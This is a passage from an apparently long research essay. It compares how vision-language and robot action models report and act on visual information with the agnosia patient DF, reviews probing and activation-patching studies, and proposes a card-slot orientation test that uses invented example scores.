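This comes close to asking one model about a scene and then testing how it acts there. In the faulty version, the verbal judgements classed all 20 feasible tasks as impossible, yet the robot completed six of them when the experimenters ignored those judgements. In the final version, the verbal judgements wrongly classed 14 impossible requests as possible, but the robot stayed still. In both versions, as with DF, the action was sometimes correct despite an incorrect verbal judgement.

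But the successful stops may not have required vision. The impossible instructions came from other suites, while the possible kitchen instructions came from the kitchen's own ten tasks. The kitchen always contains the same objects, so a model could learn which instructions belong there without using the current image. A better test would keep the instruction the same and remove the object in half of the episodes. If the robot stopped only when the object was missing, the wording could not explain the difference.

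### Answers and actions from the same model

Many VLAs start as models that can answer questions about pictures, but robot training can destroy this ability. In *Vision-Language-Action Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA on 13 standard visual question benchmarks, and it scored zero on all of them. Yet in simulation, it moved one object near another in 56 to 68 per cent of trials.

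OpenVLA gave no correct answers but acted fairly well, which resembles an extreme version of DF's dissociation. A simpler explanation is that it had lost the ability to write answers. Even after further training on descriptions and questions about robot scenes, it did not produce complete sentences in Yang and colleagues' language tests. DF also failed at matching, which ruled out a similar explanation for her. To make a comparable case for OpenVLA, an experimenter would have to show that it also fails when it can indicate what it sees without writing.

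Robot training need not have this effect. Yang and colleagues built InstructVLA, which keeps most of the original language model unchanged and trains small added modules to switch between writing and acting. It scored 77.7 per cent on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, compared with 79.1 per cent for the VLM they started from. OpenVLA scored 2.5 per cent on the same test after they retrained it on a mixture of picture questions and robot data.

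InstructVLA also has an unusual design that makes it a better candidate for a card-slot test. Its VLM passes a compact plan to the part that generates movements, which has its own image encoder. The movements can therefore draw on visual information that the VLM has lost or never used. In one comparison, average success was 45.9 per cent with a plain version of this second encoder and 23.0 per cent without it. The design only roughly resembles DF's separate supply of visual signals for action, but it means that the robot could act successfully even when the model fails to describe what is in the image.

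In practice, Yang and colleagues observed the reverse, with InstructVLA's language responses correct more often than its actions, but they do not give figures for the difference. In one failure, the gripper looked lined up with the object in the camera image but missed it, because the model had only one view and misjudged the depth. In another, the robot got stuck after a similar error.

Naming an object requires little information about distance, while grasping it requires an accurate position and a long series of good movements. InstructVLA might therefore do worse at grasping even with the same visual information available for both tasks, so worse grasping alone would not be enough to justify a comparison with optic ataxia. To make the tasks more comparable, the experimenter could ask the model how far the gripper is from the object and compare the error in its answer with the error in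 its reach.

In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to read a sum and some possible answers on a board, work out the result and pick up the matching object. $\pi_0$ grasped objects precisely but chose among them almost at random. It behaved much the same when the experimenters masked the camera that showed the board, which suggests that it relied mainly on the camera at its wrist. The precise grasps are good evidence that $\pi_0$ used vision to control its hand, but no evidence that it read the board.

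A correct choice would also need careful interpretation, because a VLA's words can guide its actions. InstructVLA did about 36 per cent better on a set of unfamiliar instructions when it could write out its reasoning before moving. If a robot writes that the lemon is the sourest fruit on the table and then picks up the lemon, its action may depend on what it wrote. An experimenter comparing answers with actions should therefore test them in separate runs and not let the robot write about the scene before it moves.

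## What looking inside a model adds, and where the patient analogy fails

When robot policies were asked for the milk but reached for the ketchup, a probe could still read "milk" from their activations. A probe can therefore show that a model contains information without showing how the model uses it.

### Decodable, used and reportable

The tilt of a slot is decodable if a probe can predict it from the model's activations for pictures the probe wasn't trained on. The model uses the tilt for a particular output if changing the tilt information inside the model changes that output to match. The tilt is reportable if the model's answers follow it when someone asks how the slot is oriented.

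DF could use the slot's tilt to guide her hand, but she could not report it. In the robots, the name of the requested object could be decoded from the policies' activations, but the policies did not use it to choose a target. Any information a model can report has to be somewhere in its activations, because the model computes its answer from them, though a badly designed probe can miss it. When we claim that a model uses information, we also have to specify which output it affects, since the same information could guide a robot's arm without affecting what the model writes.

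Information can be decodable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, trained a classifier to predict from OpenVLA's activations whether the robot would fail its task. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the classifier gave the failing run the higher risk about 71 per cent of the time, even while the robot could still recover. But the activations came from the earliest layer, averaged over the image tokens, so they were probably still close to the camera image. OpenVLA also succeeded 80 per cent of the time on one task and 12 per cent on another, so a classifier could have beaten chance by recognising the task, even if nothing in the activations indicated that a particular run was going wrong.

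### What a probe can learn by itself

The linear probe turns a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ into a score for each possible tilt, $W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$. To train it, the experimenter keeps the model's weights fixed, converts the scores to probabilities, and adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to reduce the loss $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid \mathbf{h}_i)$, where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the layer's activations for picture $i$ and $y_i$ is the picture's correct tilt. A lower loss means the probe gives the correct tilts higher probabilities.

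The experimenter supplies the labels, and the probe learns whatever rule best predicts them from the activations, without using the model's own answers.

A powerful probe may therefore compute the property on its own. The pixels of a photograph contain information about the slot's tilt, and a large network could learn to extract it, but nobody would conclude that the camera had perceived the tilt. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

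Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, and proposed a check called the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 used for parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could only get them right by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

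| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well, so its 97.3 per cent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With linear probes, accuracy was 0.6 points higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise labels.

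This matters for the three-legged ostrich because Zhou and colleagues used nonlinear probes to read the number of legs from the middle of the model. Testing the probes on held-out pictures guards against memorising, but a nonlinear probe might still combine traces of separate legs into a count that the model never formed.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the task doesn't much resemble real language. They preferred to measure how much information about the property is lost when a chosen function is applied to the activations. They also argued for using the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the total information. That is reasonable for measuring the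 total, but it makes the probe less useful for finding information that the model could easily use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that later work found the two kinds of control almost equivalent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe.

Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to design for whole sentences. Pictures pose the same difficulty. One possible control task is to photograph many doors, each with its slot at several tilts, and give each door a random label that stays the same in all its photographs. A probe that learned these labels as easily as the real tilts would have enough capacity to memorise individual doors.

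A probe's results should also be compared with a baseline, such as the results of the same probe applied to a model with random weights, because even random networks preserve a good deal of information about their input. And a model can encode a property that was useless to it in training. Belinkov describes an experiment where he and two colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, so tracking it could not help. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

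Belinkov's main caution is that a probe's success cannot show that the model uses what the probe found, because the experimenter trains the probe separately from the model. Elazar and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training linear probes for a property, such as part of speech, and deleting the directions in the activations that the probes relied on. Even when probe accuracy was high, the deletion did not always make the model much worse at predicting words. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement in sentences designed to test it. So a probe sometimes finds information that the model uses, but confirming this requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's behavior.

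### Ablation, patching and knockout

The bluntest causal intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter removes part of the model, for example by setting a layer's output to zero, and measures what the model can still do. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this to several VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Zeroing any single layer of one policy, X-VLA, reduced its success on all four LIBERO suites from around 90 per cent or more to zero. Another policy, SmolVLA, still completed 71.0 per cent of LIBERO-Goal tasks on average after losing one layer of its action module, compared with 74.8 per cent before.

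Zeroing a layer of X-VLA gives the later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Such failures therefore don't show that every layer holds the tilt of a slot or the position of a bowl.

Activation patching is gentler because it replaces activations with others that the same model produced. For the slot, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a picture of a horizontal slot.
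2. Run it on a picture of a vertical slot, with the same question, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the horizontal slot again, but at one layer replace some of the activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the model finish, and measure how far its answer moves towards "vertical".

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the movement with a restoration score. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer "vertical" for the horizontal slot, $p_V$ the probability for the vertical slot, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ the probability for the horizontal slot after patching. Then

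$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_H}{p_V - p_H}.$$

Suppose the model gives "vertical" a probability of 0.02 for the horizontal slot and 0.92 for the vertical one, and patching raises the 0.02 to 0.65. The score is $0.63/0.90 = 0.70$, so the patched activations produced 70 per cent of the effect of changing the whole picture.

Other researchers damage the picture instead of swapping it. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes adding enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restoring one component at a time to its undamaged value. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that different corruptions and measures can place the effect in different parts of a model. In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), the visual tokens had the most effect when two objects swapped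 places in the picture, but the words naming the objects had the most effect when the question was reversed to ask where B was relative to A. These results are compatible because the two changes alter different information.

The third method, attention knockout, blocks a route between parts of the model. In an attention step, the model scores every token that a given token can draw on, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The experimenter adds $-\infty$ to the scores for the chosen connections. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those weights become zero, and the others increase to keep the total at 1. Knockout does not remove information that has already reached other parts of the model. In the version that *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes, for instance, the answer can no longer draw on the image tokens, but it can still draw on words that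 received visual information earlier.

A knockout needs a control, since blocking anything might do harm. Shi and colleagues included such controls. In $\pi_{0.5}$, blocking the images lowered average success on LIBERO by 95.9 percentage points, but blocking the instruction tokens lowered it by only 1.3. In OpenVLA, blocking the whole prompt lowered success by 70.5 points, and blocking a single line-break token lowered it by 0.4. The large losses were therefore not just a side effect of the method.

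A knockout that does no harm is harder to interpret. Salazar and colleagues used patching to find the route that visual information normally takes through Qwen3-VL-4B. They changed the picture and replaced the activations of the question's words at every layer, so that these activations and the image tokens carried conflicting information. The model's answer matched the word activations in 98 per cent of cases when it had to say where one coloured shape was relative to another, but matched the image tokens every time when it had to name an object. So the model normally moves the spatial relation into the activations of the question's words before answering, but reads the object's identity directly from the image tokens.

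Yet when they blocked or corrupted that direct route, the model could still answer correctly by sending the information through the words. Someone who had tried only the knockout might have concluded that the direct route did not matter. Salazar and colleagues write that ablation can show "what models could do rather than what they normally do".

### The blue banana

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) combined probes and patching to study why a VLM shown a blue banana may call it yellow. The study tested ten VLMs on pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour. Linear probes could read the pictured colour from early layers about equally well whether the model then gave the right answer or the object's usual colour.

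They then ran nine of these models on a picture of a blue banana and, at an intermediate layer, replaced the activations with those from a picture of an ordinary yellow one. Replacing the activations of every token changed 60 to 84 per cent of the answers from the colour shown to the usual colour. A large effect was almost guaranteed, because with every token replaced, the rest of the model receives exactly what it would have received from the picture of the yellow banana.

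Replacing only the image tokens switched 51 to 84 per cent of the answers, while replacing only the text tokens switched at most 2 per cent. At that depth, the colour that determines the answer is in the image tokens. Replacing only the last token switched no more than 1 per cent, although the last token does have an effect in later layers, as Zhou and colleagues found with the ostrich.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models see well and that the failure comes when visual evidence competes with expectation. The probes support this. But the patching turned correct answers into wrong ones, so it shows how the colour reaches a correct answer, not why it fails to reach the others. They also report that the final gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicts success much better than the strength of the encoding. This is weak evidence, because the model picks its answer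 from those final scores. A stronger test would be to correct the failures. They tried this by pushing early activations towards the visual answer, but it improved accuracy by at most 3.8 per cent and sometimes made it worse.

### A robot arm that repeats another task

Grant and colleagues patched activations in robot policies throughout a whole task. They recorded the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$'s action module while the robot did one task, then gave the robot a different scene and instruction. At every moment of the new task, they replaced the activations in two of the module's layers with the recorded ones.

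Over 1,968 episodes, the robot's movement was closer to the recorded task than to the task in front of it 99.6 per cent of the time, excluding moments when it was about equally close to both. The robot completed the task in front of it in only 2.6 per cent of episodes. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The same measure of closeness gave 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the policy.

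They repeated the experiment on a real arm that could stack blocks or put a soft toy in a bowl.

| Activations put into the action module | Did the block task when told to move the toy | Did the toy task when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

When the experimenters moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there. Grant and colleagues infer that the policy had learned movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

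This is excellent evidence that the overwritten activations control the arm, but weaker evidence about how the policy normally finds things. The action module has 18 layers, and the experimenters overwrote layers 16 and 17, which seem to be the last two. By then the module has nearly finished computing the movement, so it has little opportunity to adapt to a new scene. A recording of DF's muscle signals, played back into her arm, would also send her hand to the slot's old position, and nobody would infer that she had posted the card without looking. Without the patch, moreover, the policy went to the moved object. (Policies do often fail when objects move in LIBERO-PRO, so Grant and colleagues may be right about those cases.)

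Another of their interventions avoids this problem by acting earlier, in the VLM backbone. With no instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 6 per cent of LIBERO-Goal tasks. When they inserted backbone activations recorded during the same task with its instruction, success rose to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in ordinary runs. Editing only the positions of the instruction's words also restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. So a probe can read the instruction from these policies, and the intervention shows that they can act on it, even though they often ignore it when the scene suggests a task.

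### What the scans of DF showed

Researchers have also looked inside DF's brain. Goodale and Milner first based their account of DF on her behaviour, before modern brain imaging. In *Ventral occipital lesions impair object recognition but not object-directed grasping*, James and colleagues (2003) tested that account with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

In healthy people, the lateral occipital cortex responds differently to line drawings of objects and to scrambled versions of the same drawings. In DF it did not, and a detailed structural scan showed that her lesions lay where that area should be on both sides. She recognises coloured and greyscale pictures more often than line drawings, and these produced some activity in her ventral stream, but it was more widely spread than in healthy people and did not include the damaged area. An area in her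 dorsal stream, at the front of the intraparietal sulcus, was more active when she grasped objects than when she only reached for them, as in healthy people.

The scans agree well with the behaviour, but in the terms used for models they are closer to a probe than to patching. They show that a grasping area was active while DF grasped, but not that the slot's tilt was decodable there or that her hand would have gone wrong without that area. The intervention in her case was an accident, so nobody chose which areas it damaged. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports thinning in the posterior intraparietal sulcus and a loss of vision at the lower right, along with the ventral damage.

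The difference between DF and a model is therefore one of degree. An experimenter with a model's weights can record every activation, choose which part to damage, undo the damage and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. But the recordings can still be hard to understand. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler features, and found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the cases they tried, apparently because several features carried the same information. For the leading closed models, only the companies that own them have access to the weights.

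### Where the comparison with DF breaks down

DF had seen shapes normally for 34 years before she lost the ability, and she could still draw familiar objects from memory afterward. A VLM that cannot describe the tilt of a slot may never have learned to, in which case the natural explanation is missing training rather than a damaged or disconnected part. OpenVLA is closer to DF in this respect, because it started from a model that could answer questions about pictures and lost that ability during robot training. Before calling a failure a loss, an experimenter should test an earlier version of the same model.

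Her two visual pathways are also the product of evolution. Other people have them, and work on monkeys supports the same division, so we can learn something about human brains in general from DF. A model's channels follow from its design and training, and can change with the task. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B read the position of a shape straight from the image tokens in simple synthetic pictures, but mostly used the words of the question for natural photographs. When the task was naming objects, listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted part of the information to the words. A dissociation in a model may therefore hold for only one kind of picture and one wording, and the experimenter has to vary both before attributing it to the model in general.

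A model's reports of what it sees are weaker evidence than DF's. When DF said that she could not tell how the slot was tilted, she was not imitating other people's descriptions of slots, and her failure to match the tilt supported what she said. Training teaches a VLM to produce the sort of text that accompanies a picture, including phrases such as "I can see that the slot is tilted", so it may produce that phrase whether or not the tilt affected its answer. A model's denials are no more reliable, since it can learn to say that it cannot see something in response to the wording of a question.

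In robots, some dissociations are true by construction. Jiang and colleagues describe $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T as a vision-language module joined to a separate module for movement. Let $B(x)$ be what the shared backbone computes from the picture $x$, with one part $T$ turning it into text and another part $A$ turning it into movement:

$$\text{text} = T(B(x)), \qquad \text{movement} = A(B(x)).$$

Damage to $T$ spoils the text and leaves the movement alone, while damage to $A$ does the reverse. Two damaged copies of such a robot would show a perfect double dissociation, but this would not show whether the robot has two ways of seeing, because the result is predictable from the diagram. If damage inside $B$ stopped the text from following the slot's tilt while the movement still did, that would be a discovery, because the design does not guarantee it. The same dissociation would also be a discovery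 in the original OpenVLA, which produces its movements as tokens from the language model and has no separate action module.

### Whether behavioural tests are still necessary

Someone with complete access to a model could reasonably ask whether a behavioural test like the card and slot is needed. Goodale and Milner had to infer separate processes from DF's behaviour because they could not trace information about the slot's tilt through her brain and block it at a chosen point. An experimenter can do both with a model. Internal access can also help explain why a model's answer stays the same after the slot has turned, which the answer alone does not show.

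This is a strong argument against relying on behaviour alone, but researchers still need behavioural evidence because the internal methods depend on it. A restoration score is a change in the probability of an answer, and Grant and colleagues accept a feature as a mechanism only if it changes what the robot does. Behaviour also helps researchers decide what to look for. In DF's case, the behavioural dissociation came first, and the imaging researchers used it to choose which areas and tasks to compare.

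The size of an internal difference can't show whether it matters either. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how far apart a model's activations were for the normal and recoloured pictures. The average distance was 47 times as large in DeepSeek-Janus (178.6) as in LLaVA-Next (3.8). Yet DeepSeek-Janus favoured the colour shown in 91 per cent of cases, and LLaVA-Next did so in 82 per cent. Different models use different numerical scales, so the distances mean little until one checks the models' answers.

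Neuropsychologists needed a second patient with the opposite problem because they could not damage DF's brain in a different place and test her again. Researchers with internal access to a model can damage different parts and retest it, although Plaut's work with a lesioned network gives them reason not to name those parts after the tasks that suffer. They still have to vary the input, as DF's testers turned the slot, and see which outputs change with it. In the experiment with the real arm, patching activations made the robot seem tied to fixed positions, but an ordinary run with a moved object showed that the intact policy could find it.

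## A card-slot test for a multimodal system

Searches in December 2026 found no published study that tested a VLM or a robot policy on both the posting and matching parts of the card-slot task. The test below is therefore a proposal, and the scores in its worked examples are invented.

Some researchers have come close to running this test. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports the results of clinical vision tests given to three VLMs in 2024. Storrs, one of the researchers, says in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) that a person with the models' results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia. But the models answered only in words, so nobody could look for the other half of DF's pattern, her success at posting the card through the slot. Grid2Matrix has the same limitation,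 although Zhang and colleagues cite Goodale and Milner when they define digital agnosia. Hjelm introduces DF to roboticists in *Human Visual Understanding for Cognition and Manipulation* (2019), but only as background on human vision.

### Slots, scenes and responses

The test needs a system that can both answer questions about a picture and move an arm, as InstructVLA can. If a VLM without an arm typed a wrist angle for a simulated arm, that would just be another written answer.

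A rendering program draws an upright panel with a slot in it. The slot has 12 possible tilts, 15 degrees apart, from 10 to 175 degrees clockwise from vertical. Each tilt appears once in each of 20 scenes, such as a front door, a ballot box or a ticket machine, so recognising the scene does not help a system guess the tilt. This makes 240 trials per condition.

The system responds in three ways, in separate runs so that a written answer cannot guide the arm:

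1. It states the slot's tilt in degrees clockwise from vertical, from 0 to 179.
2. It turns a card to the same tilt against a blank panel beside the slot.
3. It posts the card through the slot.

Matching and posting use the same arm, card and starting position, and both end with the card touching something. The program records the card's angle 2 cm before contact, as Hesse and Schenk did.

The experimenter should also train the system on equal numbers of posting demonstrations, matching demonstrations and written answers about tilt, all in scenes that the test does not use. A robot that has learned from 500 demonstrations of posting and none of matching will post better than it matches for reasons unrelated to vision.

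Matching measures more than perception, even in people. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, researchers increasingly think that both the ventral and dorsal streams influence pantomimed movements. For a robot, matching is another trained movement, which is one reason to also ask it to state the angle.

### Scoring the angle

A slot looks the same after half a turn, so a response can never be more than 90 degrees off. If the slot is at $s$ degrees and the response is $r$, the error is

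$$e = ((r - s + 90) \bmod 180) - 90,$$

where "mod 180" means the remainder after dividing by 180. For a slot at 10 degrees and a response of 170, the sum in the inner brackets is 250, the remainder is 70 and the error is $-20$. Plain subtraction would give 160, even though the card is only 20 degrees from the slot.

The main score is the mean absolute error over the 240 trials. Random responses produce errors spread evenly between $-90$ and 90 degrees, so their absolute error is 45 degrees on average. A system that gives the same answer every time also scores 45, because the 12 tilts are evenly spaced around the half-circle. With 240 independent random responses, the score falls between about 41.7 and 48.3 in 95 per cent of runs.

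But a score of 45 does not prove that a system is ignoring the slot. A system that reads every tilt perfectly but counts degrees anticlockwise would answer 170 for a slot at 10 degrees and 155 for a slot at 25, and its mean absolute error would be exactly 45. If it counted clockwise but started from horizontal, every answer would be 90 degrees off, twice the error expected by chance.

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a conversion for a similar problem, in which some responses had counted in the opposite direction. In the card-slot test, the experimenter should use separate practice trials to find out which convention the system follows. If the experimenter chose the convention after seeing the results, a system responding at random would be credited with the higher of its possible scores.

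A fairly low score can also mislead. A system that answers only "0" or "90", whichever is nearer, would score 22.5. If it could also answer "45" and "135", it would score 11.7.

Existing models often give a few standard answers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, showed VLMs two views of an object on a turntable and asked how far it had turned. Nine angles were possible, but three openly available models gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 91.8 to 99.6 per cent of their multiple-choice answers. They did much the same without the images. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the slant of textured surfaces, where one Qwen model answered exactly 0 degrees for 274 of 400 pictures. The tilts proposed here therefore start at 10 degrees, so that none coincides with 0, 45, 90 or 135.

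A plot of each response against the slot's tilt would reveal all of these patterns. The experimenter should also score each tilt separately, since a model can fail on just one. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether VLMs could read the directions of symbols on eye charts. In its fast mode, Claude got 98.7 per cent right on charts with mixed directions but none right on a chart where every symbol pointed up. GPT got 96.6 per cent right on that chart.

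### What the controls rule out

In the no-image condition, the system gets the same words and a blank camera feed. The tilts are balanced, so general knowledge about slots can't bring its expected score below 45. A much lower score would mean that information about the tilt was leaking some other way, perhaps through a file name or the arm's resting position after the previous trial.

Models may be able to answer less balanced tests of shape and orientation without pictures, as they did with other benchmarks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B scored 57.0 per cent on a task on the symmetry of silhouettes, with or without the images. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes a model that predicted objects' orientations without visual input, apparently from what it had learned about types of object and common scenes.

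The main 240 trials use new scenes, and another 240 use scenes from the system's training. If the system does well only in the familiar scenes, it may have memorised how each slot looked at each angle instead of learning to find a slot's tilt.

In the instruction control, each scene contains a red-framed slot and a blue-framed slot whose tilts differ by at least 30 degrees. The instruction names one slot, and the experimenter scores the response against both. This tests whether the system is responding to the more conspicuous slot, or to the one it usually used in training, rather than the named one.

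The slots should also swap places between trials. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different group from the makers of Grid2Matrix) tested six VLAs by moving the requested object or asking for another one. When they asked for another object, three VLAs still went to where the scene's original target belonged. The other three did respond to the new instruction, but usually by going to where the newly requested object had been in training, even if it was now somewhere else.

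In two of the five tasks where Zhang and colleagues moved the object, the policy had already learned to visit the new position in another task. They left those cases out of their stricter count because the arm could reach the object by accident. Both slots in the proposed test should therefore be in places that no demonstration used.

To pass this control, the system has to bring the card to the requested slot with the right tilt. A slight change in the arm's path would not be enough. Jiang and colleagues found that naming a different object changed the movements they could read from the intermediate layers of the policies they tested, even though the policies mostly kept reaching for the original object.

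On some trials, the slot turns by 30 degrees after the arm has started to move. If the arm's movement was fixed at the start, the card will arrive at the old tilt. The slot has to turn early enough for the policy to respond, because VLAs produce their movements in short runs and can adjust only when they compute the next run.

A system that fails this control may still have used vision to plan its movement. Whitwell, Milner and colleagues found that DF's grip still matched the width of objects when she could see nothing during the grasp, so a movement can be based on what the person saw beforehand. A system can also pass without understanding the request. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a policy that chose the wrong object but still followed it to a new position.

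The delay control tests whether the arm is just lining up the edge of the card with the edge of the slot in its wrist camera. The slot disappears three seconds before the system gets the signal to move, so the arm can't rely on matching the edges as it moves.

Delayed and immediate trials should come in random order. Hesse and Schenk recommend a design that Carey and colleagues used with DB, a blindsight patient who can respond to things in a part of his visual field where he reports seeing nothing. The target appeared either just before the signal to respond or four seconds earlier, so DB could not know in advance whether he would have to wait.

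Many robot policies use only the current camera images, so they will fail after a delay with the slot out of view, however well they used it while it was visible. Waiting can also disrupt the movement. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns MolmoBot, a policy that does not receive its own previous actions and seems to infer the stage of the task from the arm's motion. When the experimenters froze the arm while it was placing an object, the share of commands to keep the gripper closed fell by 68 percentage points. A robot waiting in front of a slot might therefore drop the card, so the experimenter should fix the card to the gripper.

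In another control, the experimenter hides the slot and gives its tilt in words, such as "40 degrees clockwise from vertical". If the system still can't turn the card to 40 degrees, its failure to match a visible slot is not good evidence about vision. DF's drawings from memory served a similar purpose. The experimenter can also show the slot clearly but give the wrong tilt in words, to see whether the response follows the slot or the words.

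Finally, the system might learn by trial and error during the test. To prevent this, it gets the same success signal after every attempt, and the card always meets a screen just behind the slot. As Hesse and Schenk point out, a collision in ordinary posting does not show how far off the card was. But a system that keeps learning could still benefit from such crude feedback over hundreds of trials.

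The ordinary condition and the seven controls, with three kinds of response each, come to 5,760 trials. Running them would be tedious with a real arm but easy in simulation.

### Reading and changing the encoded tilt

When a system states the wrong tilt, a linear probe can help to establish whether the right one was present in its activations. The probe should not predict $s$ directly, because slots at 1 and 179 degrees look almost the same but have very different numbers. It should predict $\cos 2s$ and $\sin 2s$, which are nearly equal for those two slots. If its predictions are $c$ and $d$, the estimated tilt is

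$$\hat{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{atan2}(d, c),$$

where atan2 gives the direction of the point $(c, d)$ as an angle. If the result is negative, one adds 180 degrees.

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) used a similar probe with the sine and cosine of the angle itself, because the rotated pictures did not look the same upside down. Four VLMs failed to state the rotation, but the probes recovered it from the models' vision encoders with an average error of less than 3 degrees.

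But that was a fairly easy test for a probe. For the two newer models, Gopinath and colleagues made 180 versions of each picture, one degree apart, trained the probe on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. Nearly every test picture was therefore almost identical to one in the training set. The probe may have learned how a particular picture changes as it turns, which would not help with a new picture. In the card-slot test, the experimenter should train the probe on some scenes and test it on others.

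Wang and colleagues did separate their objects in this way. Their models were poor at sorting rotations into small, medium and large. A probe on the models' final activations scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The models produce their answers from those same activations, so the information was still available at the last step. The objects turned on a vertical axis, like a vase on a turntable, so the result may not apply to the tilt of a slot.

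To test whether the system uses the encoded tilt, the experimenter has to change it. Suppose the probe reads 40 degrees and the experimenter edits the activations so that it reads 70. On a graph of $\cos 2s$ against $\sin 2s$, the edit rotates the point by 60 degrees, twice the change in tilt. If a response depends on this encoding, it should shift by about 30 degrees in the same direction. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

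Some edits should turn the card in the direction opposite to the edit. A robot policy may also encode the angle of its own wrist, and if an edit makes that angle seem too large, the policy should turn the wrist back. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports this effect in MolmoBot. After a single edit, the policy commanded about a third of a degree of opposite rotation for each degree of the edit. When the experimenters kept the edit in place, the wrist turned the opposite way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit. If experimenters don't predict the direction beforehand, they could count a shift either way as a success.

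Blocking a route through the model can also reveal visual information that rarely shows in its behaviour. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction can influence the movement directly or through the image tokens, which can combine an object's name with its location in the image. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object and counted how often the gripper closed on it first.

| Condition in $\pi_{0.5}$ | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
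|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image tokens blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The policy was therefore using the object's current location, but the direct route usually sent the arm to its location in training. When the object was still in that location, the arm reached it in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked.

### Four invented results

The table gives mean absolute errors, in degrees, for four imaginary systems.

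| Invented system | Stating | Matching | Posting | Average without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 45 |
| B | 43 | 44 | 6 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 42 | 43 | 45 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

System A does well on every task, but only when it has the image. If it also passes the controls with new scenes and two slots, patterns in text and remembered movements don't explain its performance well. But it may have learned three separate routes from picture to response, with no shared estimate of the tilt. Comparing its errors across tasks would help settle this. If A overstates the tilt by 8 degrees for the same slots where it turns the card 8 degrees too far, the responses probably share an estimate, or at least an early stage of processing.

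System B resembles DF, but before comparing them, the experimenter should check the trials that gave the tilt in words. If B's errors in stating and matching fall to 3 degrees there, it can write down an angle and turn a card to it, so its difficulty is getting the angle from the picture. B might still post well only by lining up edges in the wrist camera. This would also explain why it can't match, because the matching task has no slot under the card. If B posts just as well after a delay, that explanation fails.

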